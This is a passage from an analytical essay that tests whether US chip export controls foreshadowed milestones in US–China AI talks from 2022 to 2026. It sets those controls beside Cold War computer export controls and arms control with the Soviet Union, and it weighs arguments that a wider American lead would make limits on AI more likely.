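BIS greatly tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, when it released the second round. The first milestone in the AI talks came 29 days later, on 15 November, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials would discuss AI.

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by agencies including the science ministry and the internet regulator. Beijing seems to have treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, while Washington treated it as a specialised discussion of risk. RSIS's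 *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes the participants as mid-level and notes that neither government expected concrete results.

Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that American officials raised China's "misuse of AI" without explaining what they meant, and that Chinese officials objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. Chip controls have therefore been a Chinese grievance in the AI talks since the first session, but China still took part.

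The talks never had a second round. RSIS had warned that export controls might derail them and that a second Trump administration might suspend them altogether. The memory controls came on 2 December 2024 and Trump's inauguration followed seven weeks later, so the dates alone don't show which one stopped the talks. The change of president looks like the better explanation, because Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about AI safety talks and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the standstill to that administration's arrival.

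On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and made their statement on human control over nuclear weapons, a subject RSIS had suggested in May. The statement was the most the two governments achieved on AI under Biden. BIS released one of its largest tightenings of export controls 16 days later. Officials must have been drafting those long, detailed controls while preparing the Lima statement, and the Biden administration evidently saw no contradiction in doing both.

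### Ten months of looser controls

The best test of the barometer came after July 2025. Washington loosened its controls four times between 2 July 2025 and mid-January 2026, but the two governments held no official AI talks in that period. The next milestone was the Beijing summit of May 2026, 316 days after the first loosening.

The loosenings may have worked with a delay, but the Beijing summit also came after Washington tightened controls in April, May and September 2025. If we allow a delay of ten months, we could link almost any event in 2025 to the summit.

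### Beijing and Washington in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, but Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but then said he wanted some. DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

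Chip controls hardly featured at the summit. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called them "not a major topic of discussion". According to Fudan University, Trump told reporters first that the subject had not come up, then that it had. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes their absence partly to Beijing needing less relief as Chinese chipmaking improves. News of the H200 licences came out during the visit, but neither government presented them and the AI dialogue as parts of one bargain.

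Preparations for the dialogue then continued through several disputes. BIS issued its reminder about foreign units of Chinese firms on 31 May. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported on 4 June that MOFCOM had told Washington to correct its "erroneous practices". Reuters first reported the planned dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times, which expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda. Two weeks later Beijing retaliated against a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) lists tighter export controls on drones, a security review of imported printers and penalties on six American entities.

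The first session took place in September anyway, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that MOFCOM announced the session on 24 September and said it was held "under" the trade consultation mechanism. That arrangement gives the AI talks regular meetings and senior officials, but if the trade talks collapsed, the AI talks would lose their forum.

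Xi was then in Washington on a state visit, which ended on 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces what each government published. The two texts are almost the same, and both include a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. They differ on when officials would next meet, with "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that this meeting took place.

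Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met. The Washington texts rank as a shared statement on the outcome ladder.

### What revived the talks

Loosening chip controls brought no AI talks in 2025. The most likely candidate for what had changed by the spring of 2026 is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. In his CNBC interview at the Beijing summit, Bessent called Mythos a "step function jump" in the power of AI models and predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. In an earlier interview he had spoken of "a step change in the power of one large language model" over the previous month. Geopolitechs had already raised the possibility, in the title of an article, that Mythos was restarting the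 safety dialogue.

The content of the proposed protocol fits this explanation. Washington wanted to stop criminals and terrorists from obtaining such models, and according to Fudan University, analysts fear that these groups could use the models to disrupt the global financial system. Dealing with that danger is part of a treasury secretary's job, and it threatens China as much as the United States. Chip sales and the trade truce would not have led the two governments to this subject.

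Mythos explains Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's, but Beijing had less need to change. It had sent officials to the Geneva talks seven months after a large tightening of export controls, and Washington was the side that lost interest in 2025. The truce also helped by giving the presidents a reason to keep meeting, and David Sacks's departure from his White House post in March 2026 helped put AI diplomacy in Bessent's hands. By September, prominent people in technology and politics had also spent weeks calling for stricter AI rules, according to ChinaTechNews.

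Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". If he believes this, tightening controls to protect that lead would make talks easier for him to defend, and it would be misleading to read the tightening as a sign of worse prospects for an agreement. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times read the American interest in talks as fear of losing the lead. Each account favors the side that gives it, but both hold that Washington came to the talks because of what AI models could do, and neither treats access to chips as a concession needed to get talks.

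### The remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule is the hardest to square with the view that chip controls are a sign of the diplomatic mood. BIS made it public on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. The threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster describe several clauses that make the rule hard to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them. An operator that imported its chips for other customers needs permission to rent them later to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days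 from 19 November to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is a company headquartered in the United States. Washington cited the risk that companies there would pass chips on to China. One suspected case involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company with roots in a Chinese gaming firm, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion. No public document links the rule to this inquiry, but the inquiry shows that officials had been worried about the region for at least a year before the Shenzhen summit.

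It is unusually hard to tell who in Washington wanted the rule, because BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over foreign sales of advanced chips and that officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

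The Treasury's part is notable because Bessent also runs the trade talks and represents the United States in the AI dialogue, so the same department was tightening controls on China and talking to China about AI. It may have wanted leverage for the next round of talks, which is how Bessent later explained the H20 control. It may have thought that the two policies belonged together, or it may have taken over the drafting because Commerce was reluctant or slow. The administration may also have been worried about Congress, since Morrison Foerster notes that observers were predicting intense oversight of its record on chip diversion. Washington could have had any of these motives without becoming more or less willing to talk about AI.

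### What Beijing threatened and what it did

Beijing responded on 17 November with two statements. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and contrary to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) said it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" but hoped to settle the matter through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

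Such language is a poor guide to what Beijing will do. Four weeks earlier, Washington had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. MOFCOM protested and promised "all necessary measures", but Beijing did not cancel the AI dialogue. In the same statement, MOFCOM urged Washington to "make good use" of it, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) shows.

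Trump landed in Shenzhen on 18 November, and Xi met him at the airport, which according to Ng he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The next day the two men talked for an hour on the sidelines of the summit of APEC, the group of Asia-Pacific economies. Their accounts of what they decided about AI differ. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent described a narrower agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

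The Shenzhen meeting therefore counts as talks rather than a shared statement. A reasonable test of a shared statement is whether both governments publish nearly identical texts, as they did after the Washington summit, and they did not do so after Shenzhen. The remote-access rule may have been the reason. Chinese officials could well have been unwilling to sign a text on AI three days after a rule they considered a breach of faith. But an hour on the sidelines of a large conference usually produces less agreed text than a three-day state visit, and nobody has reported that a draft existed. The meeting went ahead despite the rule, so any harm was limited to the loss of a sentence or two of shared text.

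Beijing's later actions are more informative than its statements. According to Xinhua, its suspension of the gallium ban was due to end on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire. MOFCOM extended it three days before that date.

There was no sign of any other countermeasure by 5 December, 19 days after the rule became public. Beijing has been much quicker in the past, answering the December 2024 controls in one day and the Affiliates Rule in ten. But it has reasons to wait. The trade truce and the extended suspension will both have come up for renewal by the time the 90-day grace period ends on 17 February 2027. Beijing can hold its answer back for those negotiations, and by then it will know how many licences Washington is granting.

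### The dates side by side

Comparing controls with talks requires choosing a date for each. BIS released the December 2024 rule on 2 December, but the Federal Register version, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), is dated 5 December. BIS released the 2023 rules on 17 October and published them in the Federal Register on 25 October. Using the later date would shorten the interval before Woodside from 29 days to 21. At the time of the Shenzhen meeting, the remote-access rule was zero days old counting from its entry into force, three from its release and four from the date on the press release.

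The tables list each control change under the day the affected companies or governments learned of it, except for the January 2026 rule, which is listed under its publication date. Meetings that lasted several days are listed under the date of the main talks or the final announcement.

| Date | AI milestone | Level on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside: agreement to hold AI talks | Talks |
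| 14 May 2024 | Geneva: officials meet | Talks |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima: human control over nuclear weapons | Shared statement |
| 14 May 2026 | Beijing: agreement to launch a dialogue | Talks |
| 25 September 2026 | Washington: dialogue and plans for an incident channel | Shared statement |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen: presidents discuss guardrails | Talks |

For each control change that was medium or large for Chinese users, the second table gives the number of days since the previous milestone and until the next one.

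| Control change | Direction | Last milestone before | Next milestone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first broad limits | Tighter | None | Woodside, 404 |
| 17 October 2023: second round | Tighter | None | Woodside, 29 |
| 2 December 2024: memory and tools | Tighter | Lima, 16 | Beijing, 528 |
| 13 January 2025: AI diffusion rule | Tighter, on paper | Lima, 58 | Beijing, 486 |
| 9 April 2025: H20 licence requirement | Tighter | Lima, 144 | Beijing, 400 |
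| Late May 2025: chip-design software | Tighter | Lima, about 190 | Beijing, about 350 |
| 2 July 2025: software requirement dropped | Looser | Lima, 228 | Beijing, 316 |
| 14 July 2025: H20 licences promised | Looser | Lima, 240 | Beijing, 304 |
| 29 September 2025: Affiliates Rule | Tighter | Lima, 317 | Beijing, 227 |
| 10 November 2025: Affiliates Rule suspended | Looser | Lima, 359 | Beijing, 185 |
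| 15 January 2026: H200 review | Looser | Lima, 425 | Beijing, 119 |
| 16 November 2026: remote access | Tighter | Washington, 52 | Shenzhen, 3 |

Nine of the twelve rows end at the same Beijing summit, so their waits in the last column amount to one observation. The waits after loosenings, from 119 to 316 days, are shorter than those after most tightenings only because most of the loosenings came later in the same long gap. The difference therefore doesn't show that loosening controls leads to talks sooner.

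### How many matches chance would produce

Four of the six milestones (Woodside, Lima, Washington and Shenzhen) fell within 60 days of a change in the table. This is weak evidence of a connection, because much of the calendar lies within 60 days of some change.

There are 1,521 days from 7 October 2022 to 5 December 2026, counting both ends. A change covers 60 days on either side and the day itself, or 121 days in all. Where the periods overlap, each day counts once. That leaves four blocks:

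- 7 October to 6 December 2022, 61 days, because the count starts with the first rule.
- 18 August to 16 December 2023, 121 days.
- 3 October 2024 to 16 March 2026, 530 days, because the changes came so close together.
- 17 September to 5 December 2026, 80 days.

They total 792 days, or 52 percent of the period. Six milestones placed at random would therefore produce 6 × 0.52 = 3.1 matches on average, compared with the actual four. If each milestone were an independent draw, four or more matches would occur by chance about 38 percent of the time, so the result is no evidence of a connection.

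The answer depends on which changes count, so it is worth trying other definitions.

| Changes counted | Days covered | Share of the period | Matches expected | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large only | 383 | 25% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Medium and large | 792 | 52% | 3.1 | 4 |
| Every change, however small | About 1,140 | 75% | 4.5 | 6 |

With every change included, all six milestones have a match. The Geneva meeting came 40 days after BIS corrected some errors in its 2023 rules, and the Beijing meeting came 17 days before the reminder about foreign subsidiaries. The corrections are not a plausible reason for Chinese diplomats to have gone to Geneva. With a loose enough list of changes, an observer could find a "signal" near any meeting.

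A control change is useful for forecasting only if it also comes before the talks. Only Woodside and Shenzhen came within 60 days after a medium or large change. Those 60-day periods cover 566 days, or 37 percent of the total, so chance alone would produce 2.2 matches on average, slightly more than the two that occurred.

The one striking result comes from counting just the large changes, where chance would produce four or more matches only about 4 percent of the time. But all four large changes were tightenings, so taken at face value, the result would mean that severe chip controls coincide with AI diplomacy.

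### The calendar behind both

The striking result is mostly due to the time of year. The large tightenings all came between 7 October and 2 December. APEC leaders meet in mid-November, and the presidents met at or alongside their gatherings in Woodside, Lima and Shenzhen. A mid-November meeting is within 60 days of any date in that year's 7 October to 2 December window. Each of these three milestones was therefore certain to match if BIS issued a large tightening that autumn, which it did in four of the five years from 2022 to 2026. At that rate, we would expect 2.4 matches out of three, and there were three.

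The six milestones are also far from independent. Geneva carried out the agreement made at Woodside, and Washington and Shenzhen followed from Beijing. There may be only three separate events, under two American presidents, and three is too few for any statistical test to show much.

The milestones in the AI talks match presidential meetings better than they match changes in chip controls, and all except Geneva happened at such a meeting. But not every meeting led to AI talks. Biden and Xi did not set them up when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022, 38 days after the first controls, and neither did Trump and Xi when they agreed on the trade truce in Busan in October 2025. At the productive meetings, at least one side seems to have arrived worried about AI itself. ChatGPT had made AI a subject for heads of government by late 2023, and Mythos had added to the concern by May 2026.

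Chip controls are only one source of tension between the US and China, so a broader measure of hostility would be a useful check. The economists John Rogers, Bo Sun and Tony Sun have built an index of US–China tension from newspaper articles, but it would need careful handling because a big chip rule gets heavy coverage and so raises the index by itself. The quarrels of 2026 offer a rougher check. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, shortly before the summit, Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran strike American forces, and a White House memo accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an industrial scale. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed, federal prosecutors charged a Californian mayor with acting as an illegal Chinese agent. The presidents still agreed to the AI dialogue. China's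 August countermeasures, which came 51 days before the Washington texts, did not stop those texts either.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in December, within 60 days of the remote-access rule. The meeting will therefore count as another match whatever happens, and any AI announcement there will look like a response to the rule.

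## An older test: computer exports and arms control with the Soviet Union

The record of AI talks has only six milestones, too few to show whether chip controls and diplomacy change together. The Cold War record is longer. From 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, and computers became the main item in dispute. From November 1969 Washington and Moscow were also negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. If export controls reveal how willing two rivals are to accept limits, they should have done so during the Cold War too.

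### How CoCom worked

The allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to decide which goods to withhold. It began work on 1 January 1950 and met in Paris. It was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress. Its members, mostly NATO countries and Japan, kept secret lists of goods. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country needed an exception, which every member had to approve.

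CoCom nearly always approved requests for exceptions. In 1977 it turned down 31 of 1,087, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Yet about half the requests in the 1970s came from the United States, because American firms led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up well over half of the 1977 total.

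Delays were as hard to interpret then as they are now. The United States regularly missed CoCom's 18-day decision deadline. Some allies suspected it of holding up their sales to help American competitors, but Congress's auditors found that some of the US officials involved had never heard of the deadline.

### Détente: the licence as a reward

After President Nixon took office in January 1969, his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, practised "linkage", treating every part of the relationship with Moscow as connected to the rest. Kissinger wanted to grant trade in small doses when the Soviets cooperated and withhold it when they didn't. *Debate Around U.S. Foreign Trade Legislation as an Element of Détente* (Yungblyud and Ilyin, 2023) quotes Nixon's version of the policy from May 1969: "if our political relations improved, increased trade would follow".

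The first loosening was not part of this plan. Nixon signed a more liberal export law on 30 December 1969, six weeks after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki, but he had not wanted to change the law. The pressure came from Congress and business. The law's Senate sponsors complained that about 1,100 non-military items on the American list were missing from CoCom's, so allied firms could sell them freely. In the spring of 1970, with no progress on arms or on Vietnam, Nixon's administration pressed Ford to abandon plans to help build a Soviet vehicle plant.

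Linkage worked as intended the following year. The British firm International Computers Limited wanted to sell two machines, worth over £5 million, to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. Washington objected, and Prime Minister Edward Heath raised the matter with Nixon in December 1970. Nixon wrote to Heath on 12 May 1971 that an arrangement "should be possible", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1971). The breakthrough in the arms talks came on 20 May. Four days later Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Nixon had agreed to the computer sale and to licences for American manufacturing equipment.

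Nixon's letter came before the breakthrough, but the White House probably knew by then that a deal was close, because Kissinger had been bargaining privately with Dobrynin since January (University of Virginia Press, *Nixon and Arms Control*). The public did not hear about the computers until 2 July, when Heath told Parliament that the Americans had withdrawn their objection (Hansard (1971)). A forecaster relying on public information would have learned of the licence six weeks after the breakthrough it was supposed to predict.

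Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first SALT agreements in May 1972, limiting anti-missile systems and freezing the number of long-range missile launchers. A trade agreement followed in October, and controls on computers continued to ease. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (March 1974) raised the processing speed allowed under a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Faster machines got case-by-case review. Washington kept restricting the technology for making computers, much as it has recently offered China chips but not the tools to make them. In November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a second treaty, SALT II.

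The direction of export controls would therefore have predicted the arms control outcome in the early 1970s, partly because both depended on progress in ending the Vietnam War. According to *The Decade of Détente* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kissinger later said he had made such progress "something of a condition" for advances on both trade and arms limitation. When Moscow became more helpful, export licences and treaties both became easier to get.

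But officials never fully agreed that controls should follow diplomacy. In January 1973, Johnson reported to Nixon in *Study of the COCOM System* that the State and Commerce departments wanted to fit the controls to "changing political and economic relationships". The Defense Department thought only a change in the military relationship could justify changing them. The meaning of a licence therefore depended on which department had prevailed.

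Arms control talks also continued through a trade dispute in the mid-1970s. In December 1974 Congress capped government-backed credit for trade with the Soviet Union at $300 million and denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow renounced the 1972 trade agreement, but the SALT II negotiations continued.

### A computer for the Olympics

In July 1978 Soviet courts were trying two well-known dissidents, Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg. President Carter responded by cancelling the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Univac computer to the Soviet news agency TASS and requiring licenses for oil technology exports (Time's *Is trade a good weapon?*). TASS wanted the computer for news coverage of the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, supported the cancellation, while the State and Commerce departments reportedly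 opposed it (the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. European Allies Urged to Protest Against the Soviet Trials*).

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was in Geneva that month, discussing SALT II with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Documents in the Office of the Historian's *July–December 1978* show that the talks continued after the cancellation. Carter received Gromyko at the White House in September, and Vance went to Moscow in October. Vance complained afterward that the Soviets had missed a chance to finish the treaty, and recalled that limits on cruise missiles had been one of the difficult issues. Carter reversed the TASS decision in April 1979, and he and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June.

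The refusal was a signal about human rights, not arms control, so a forecaster who lowered the odds of a treaty in July 1978 would have been wrong. Carter had earlier rejected linking human rights to other issues, as Shindler's *Vance leaves empty-handed* noted at the time, and in practice he kept the arms talks separate from the dispute over the trials. The trade sanction was also selective, because the administration was expected to let Dresser Industries sell the Soviets a $144 million factory for oil-drilling bits, a sale Senator Henry Jackson also wanted to stop, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union*.

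The reversal in April 1979 would have been a correct sign that an arms control agreement was coming, but by then the negotiators had nearly finished. It came too late for Sperry Univac, which had already lost the contract to a French firm.

Carter had refused another computer for different reasons. Control Data wanted to sell Moscow a Cyber 76, and Defense Department scientists objected because the Pentagon used an earlier model to process satellite data and track Soviet submarines (Time). That refusal was based on the machine's capabilities, while the TASS refusal was a response to the Soviet government's actions. American law treated the two cases differently because, as the Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* explains, it separated controls for national security from controls for foreign policy. A simple record of tightenings would not show this difference.

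### Afghanistan

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on ratifying SALT II. The next day he announced that he would restrict grain sales to the Soviet Union and stop licensing high technology. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow*, his administration suspended existing high-technology licences rather than revoking them so that it could restore them if relations improved.

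This time export controls and arms control moved in the same direction, since the Senate never ratified SALT II. But the new controls weren't an early sign of this, because they came a day after Carter had shelved the treaty. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan caused both decisions, so news of the invasion would have been enough to forecast the treaty's fate. SALT II had already been in difficulty since the previous summer, when a dispute broke out over a Soviet brigade in Cuba.

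The claim that SALT II failed also needs some qualification, because both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. In October 1980, with the technology embargo still in place, American and Soviet officials opened preliminary talks in Geneva on missiles in Europe. The negotiation that began there broke down in 1983 but produced a treaty in 1987.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the missile treaty

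In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom rules prohibited. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the control systems. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. The sale became public in the spring of 1987, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol that summer. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and then strengthened its export law.

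Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed each side to inspect the other's sites. It would count as a checkable limit on the outcome ladder.

An observer watching the export controls would have predicted the opposite. The controls tightened because investigators had discovered an old violation. They happened to discover it in the same year that Gorbachev dropped his demand that any missile deal also restrict American missile defences. The anger was also directed mostly at allies. The Current News Analysis & Research Service's *Technology Security*, a Pentagon press digest, lists a report that Norway was tightening its controls and a House bill to stop selling the Aegis naval weapon system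 to Japan. The same issue has an item on Gorbachev's visit to the United States. None of these enforcement measures required Reagan to change his mind about a treaty, or gave Gorbachev much reason to refuse one.

### Six cases and a rival forecaster

| Control change | Direction | Arms control outcome | Did the direction match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1971: British computers approved | Looser | First SALT agreements, May 1972 | Yes |
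| March 1974: computer threshold raised | Looser | Outline of SALT II, November 1974 | Yes |
| July 1978: TASS computer refused | Tighter | SALT II signed, June 1979 | No |
| April 1979: TASS refusal reversed | Looser | SALT II signed, June 1979 | Yes |
| January 1980: high-technology licences suspended | Tighter | SALT II never ratified | Yes, but after the treaty was shelved |
| 1987: tightening after Toshiba–Kongsberg | Tighter | INF treaty signed, December 1987 | No |

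A forecaster who expected progress in arms control after export controls were loosened, and failure after they were tightened, would have been right in four of the six cases. Predicting progress every time would have been right in five. The choice of cases favors that second approach, because people looking for episodes to study tend to pick years with treaties. Still, the comparison shows that four correct predictions are weak evidence that the controls were a useful guide. All three loosenings came before some success in arms control, while the three tightenings were followed by two successes and a failure. On this evidence, loosening predicted success slightly better than tightening predicted failure.

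The largest loosening came at the very end, in June 1990, when CoCom's members agreed to lift many of their restrictions. The Soviet military threat in Europe had already declined by then, as the Heritage Foundation noted that summer. Again, the change in controls followed a political change that was already visible.

### When a licence carried a message

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1993), a history of CoCom, distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods because of their military value, from tactical linkage, which grants or withholds trade to get a particular concession. This distinction helps separate the informative cases from the rest. Under a strategic embargo, a licence depends on the machine and the buyer. In 1974, for example, the US government had the Pentagon lead a task force on whether safeguards could make it safe to sell large computers to the Soviet Union.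 One of these computers was an IBM system for Intourist, the state travel agency (Department of Defense, *INTOURIST Reservation System*, 1975). An observer would have learned about computers and safeguards from the task force's answer, but hardly anything about SALT.

Under tactical linkage, a government can use an export licence to send a message, provided that it ties the licence to a particular subject and the other government knows about the tie. The Serpukhov computers met both conditions in May 1971, because Kissinger himself told Dobrynin about them days after the arms breakthrough. The TASS refusal was also a message, but on a different subject. The Toshiba measures enforced the embargo and were not a message to Moscow about missiles. By this test, the H20 reversal of 2025 is closer to the TASS case than to the Serpukhov one, since American officials tied it to magnets and not to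 AI.

Linkage weakened allies' support for the controls, which Mastanduno connects with the decline of CoCom's embargo in the 1970s. Allies would help to withhold a computer that could guide missiles, but they were less willing to follow Washington's changing opinion of Moscow. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that the TASS reversal had bewildered them, and they didn't want decisions on re-export licences to depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. Controls become harder to maintain for security as a government uses them more to send messages.

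### Where the comparison fails

The arms treaties limited missiles, launchers and anti-missile systems. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* argues that access to Western computing during détente helped the Soviet armed forces considerably, but a computer sold to a physics institute did not count toward the treaty limits. AI chips would be central to any limit on AI, so selling them changes the amount of computing power that negotiators would have to limit. The Soviet record therefore can't show what happens when export controls and a treaty cover the same goods.

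Trade between the blocs was also small. Two-way trade between the United States and the Soviet Union was $2.3 billion in 1976, or roughly $13 billion in today's prices. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, the company expected to lose more than that in H20 sales alone. The communist economies of the early Cold War had chosen to isolate themselves from the West, while China is deeply integrated into the world economy (Jamestown Foundation, 2023). Moscow also had no leverage comparable to China's control over rare earths. Arms talks survived the TASS refusal, but that is weak evidence that AI talks would survive a much more expensive dispute over chips.

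The arms talks were also well established by 1978. SALT had been running for almost nine years and had already produced two agreements, so one cancelled sale was unlikely to end it. The US–China dialogue on AI held its first session only in September 2026, so a dispute of the same size could do it more damage.

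## What tightening and loosening each imply for limits on AI

The Soviet record has no precedent for a treaty that limits the same goods as the export controls, so analysts argue from how they expect the US and Chinese governments to behave. Some expect tighter controls to make limits on AI more likely, and others expect them to make limits less likely. A few think export controls and limits on AI should be kept separate. Most of these arguments include predictions, and events since 2022 already provide evidence for or against some of them.

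### Tightening to widen the American lead

Chris McGuire handled technology policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recommends narrow safety talks combined with "maximum pressure" on chips. The argument has four premises:

1. Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists with a dangerous model, so it uses safety talks to seek American technology.
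2. As long as it thinks it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that slows it down, or accept one and break it.
3. Tighter controls could stretch the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24.
4. A China that far behind would want limits on American AI badly enough to accept some itself. It would then comply, because it would expect superior American models to catch it cheating.

McGuire also writes that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, a country eight months behind would have a quarter of the leader's capability, and one 24 months behind would have a sixty-fourth. Capability is too loosely defined for such exact fractions, but the large difference between them helps explain why McGuire thinks the extra months would change Beijing's attitude.

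The AI company Anthropic made a similar case in *2028* (2026), published on 14 May during the Beijing summit. The paper calls for an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Part of its argument doesn't depend on Chinese cooperation. It argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will rush out models without proper testing and governments will hesitate to regulate, while a long lead would give both more time. The paper also expects a lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, though it says little about how the bargaining would go.

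Domino Theory, an online magazine, reports that at the summit Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted the two countries would be "having the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us". According to Fudan University, he also said China was interested in guardrails because of the American lead. But his protocol was aimed at criminals and terrorists. If he is right, the lead brought China to talks about third parties, which is much less than accepting limits on itself.

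McGuire's own account of nuclear negotiations with Moscow is a problem for the fourth premise. He says the talks produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the first two agreements followed within nine months. The United States had been ahead in nuclear weapons since 1945, but it took the crisis to produce an agreement. When the two sides began negotiating limits on missile launchers in 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many long-range land-based missiles as the United States. McGuire considers waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban crisis and rejects it as a gamble on disaster. That is a good reason not to wait for a crisis, but it isn't evidence that a lead would produce an agreement.

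Both countries also have to sign an agreement, and a longer American lead gives China more reason to do so but the United States less. McGuire, who expects China to have "little leverage", doesn't explain why Washington would then accept even modest constraints. The best explanation is probably that American leaders might come to fear their own country's models.

The third premise is the easiest to check. After four years of controls, McGuire puts the Chinese lag at eight months, Anthropic at several months or more, and Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, at three to six months. None of these estimates is near 18 months. In a podcast debate with Mallaby, McGuire explained that the controls leak and that they hurt more as training needs grow. Mallaby got him to agree, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that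 the hole left by Chinese access to rented American chips was bigger than the part of the policy officials could enforce. The November 2026 remote-access rule targets much of that access. McGuire also said China might lack the computing power for a frontier training run by 2027 or 2028. If Chinese models are still less than a year behind at the end of 2028, despite serious enforcement, the premise will look wrong.

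If this argument is right, a gap should widen over a year or more, after which Chinese delegations should include more engineers and ask less about chips. Talks need not follow a tightening within weeks, so the 60-day comparisons in the record of AI talks can't count for or against the argument.

### Tightening as a provocation

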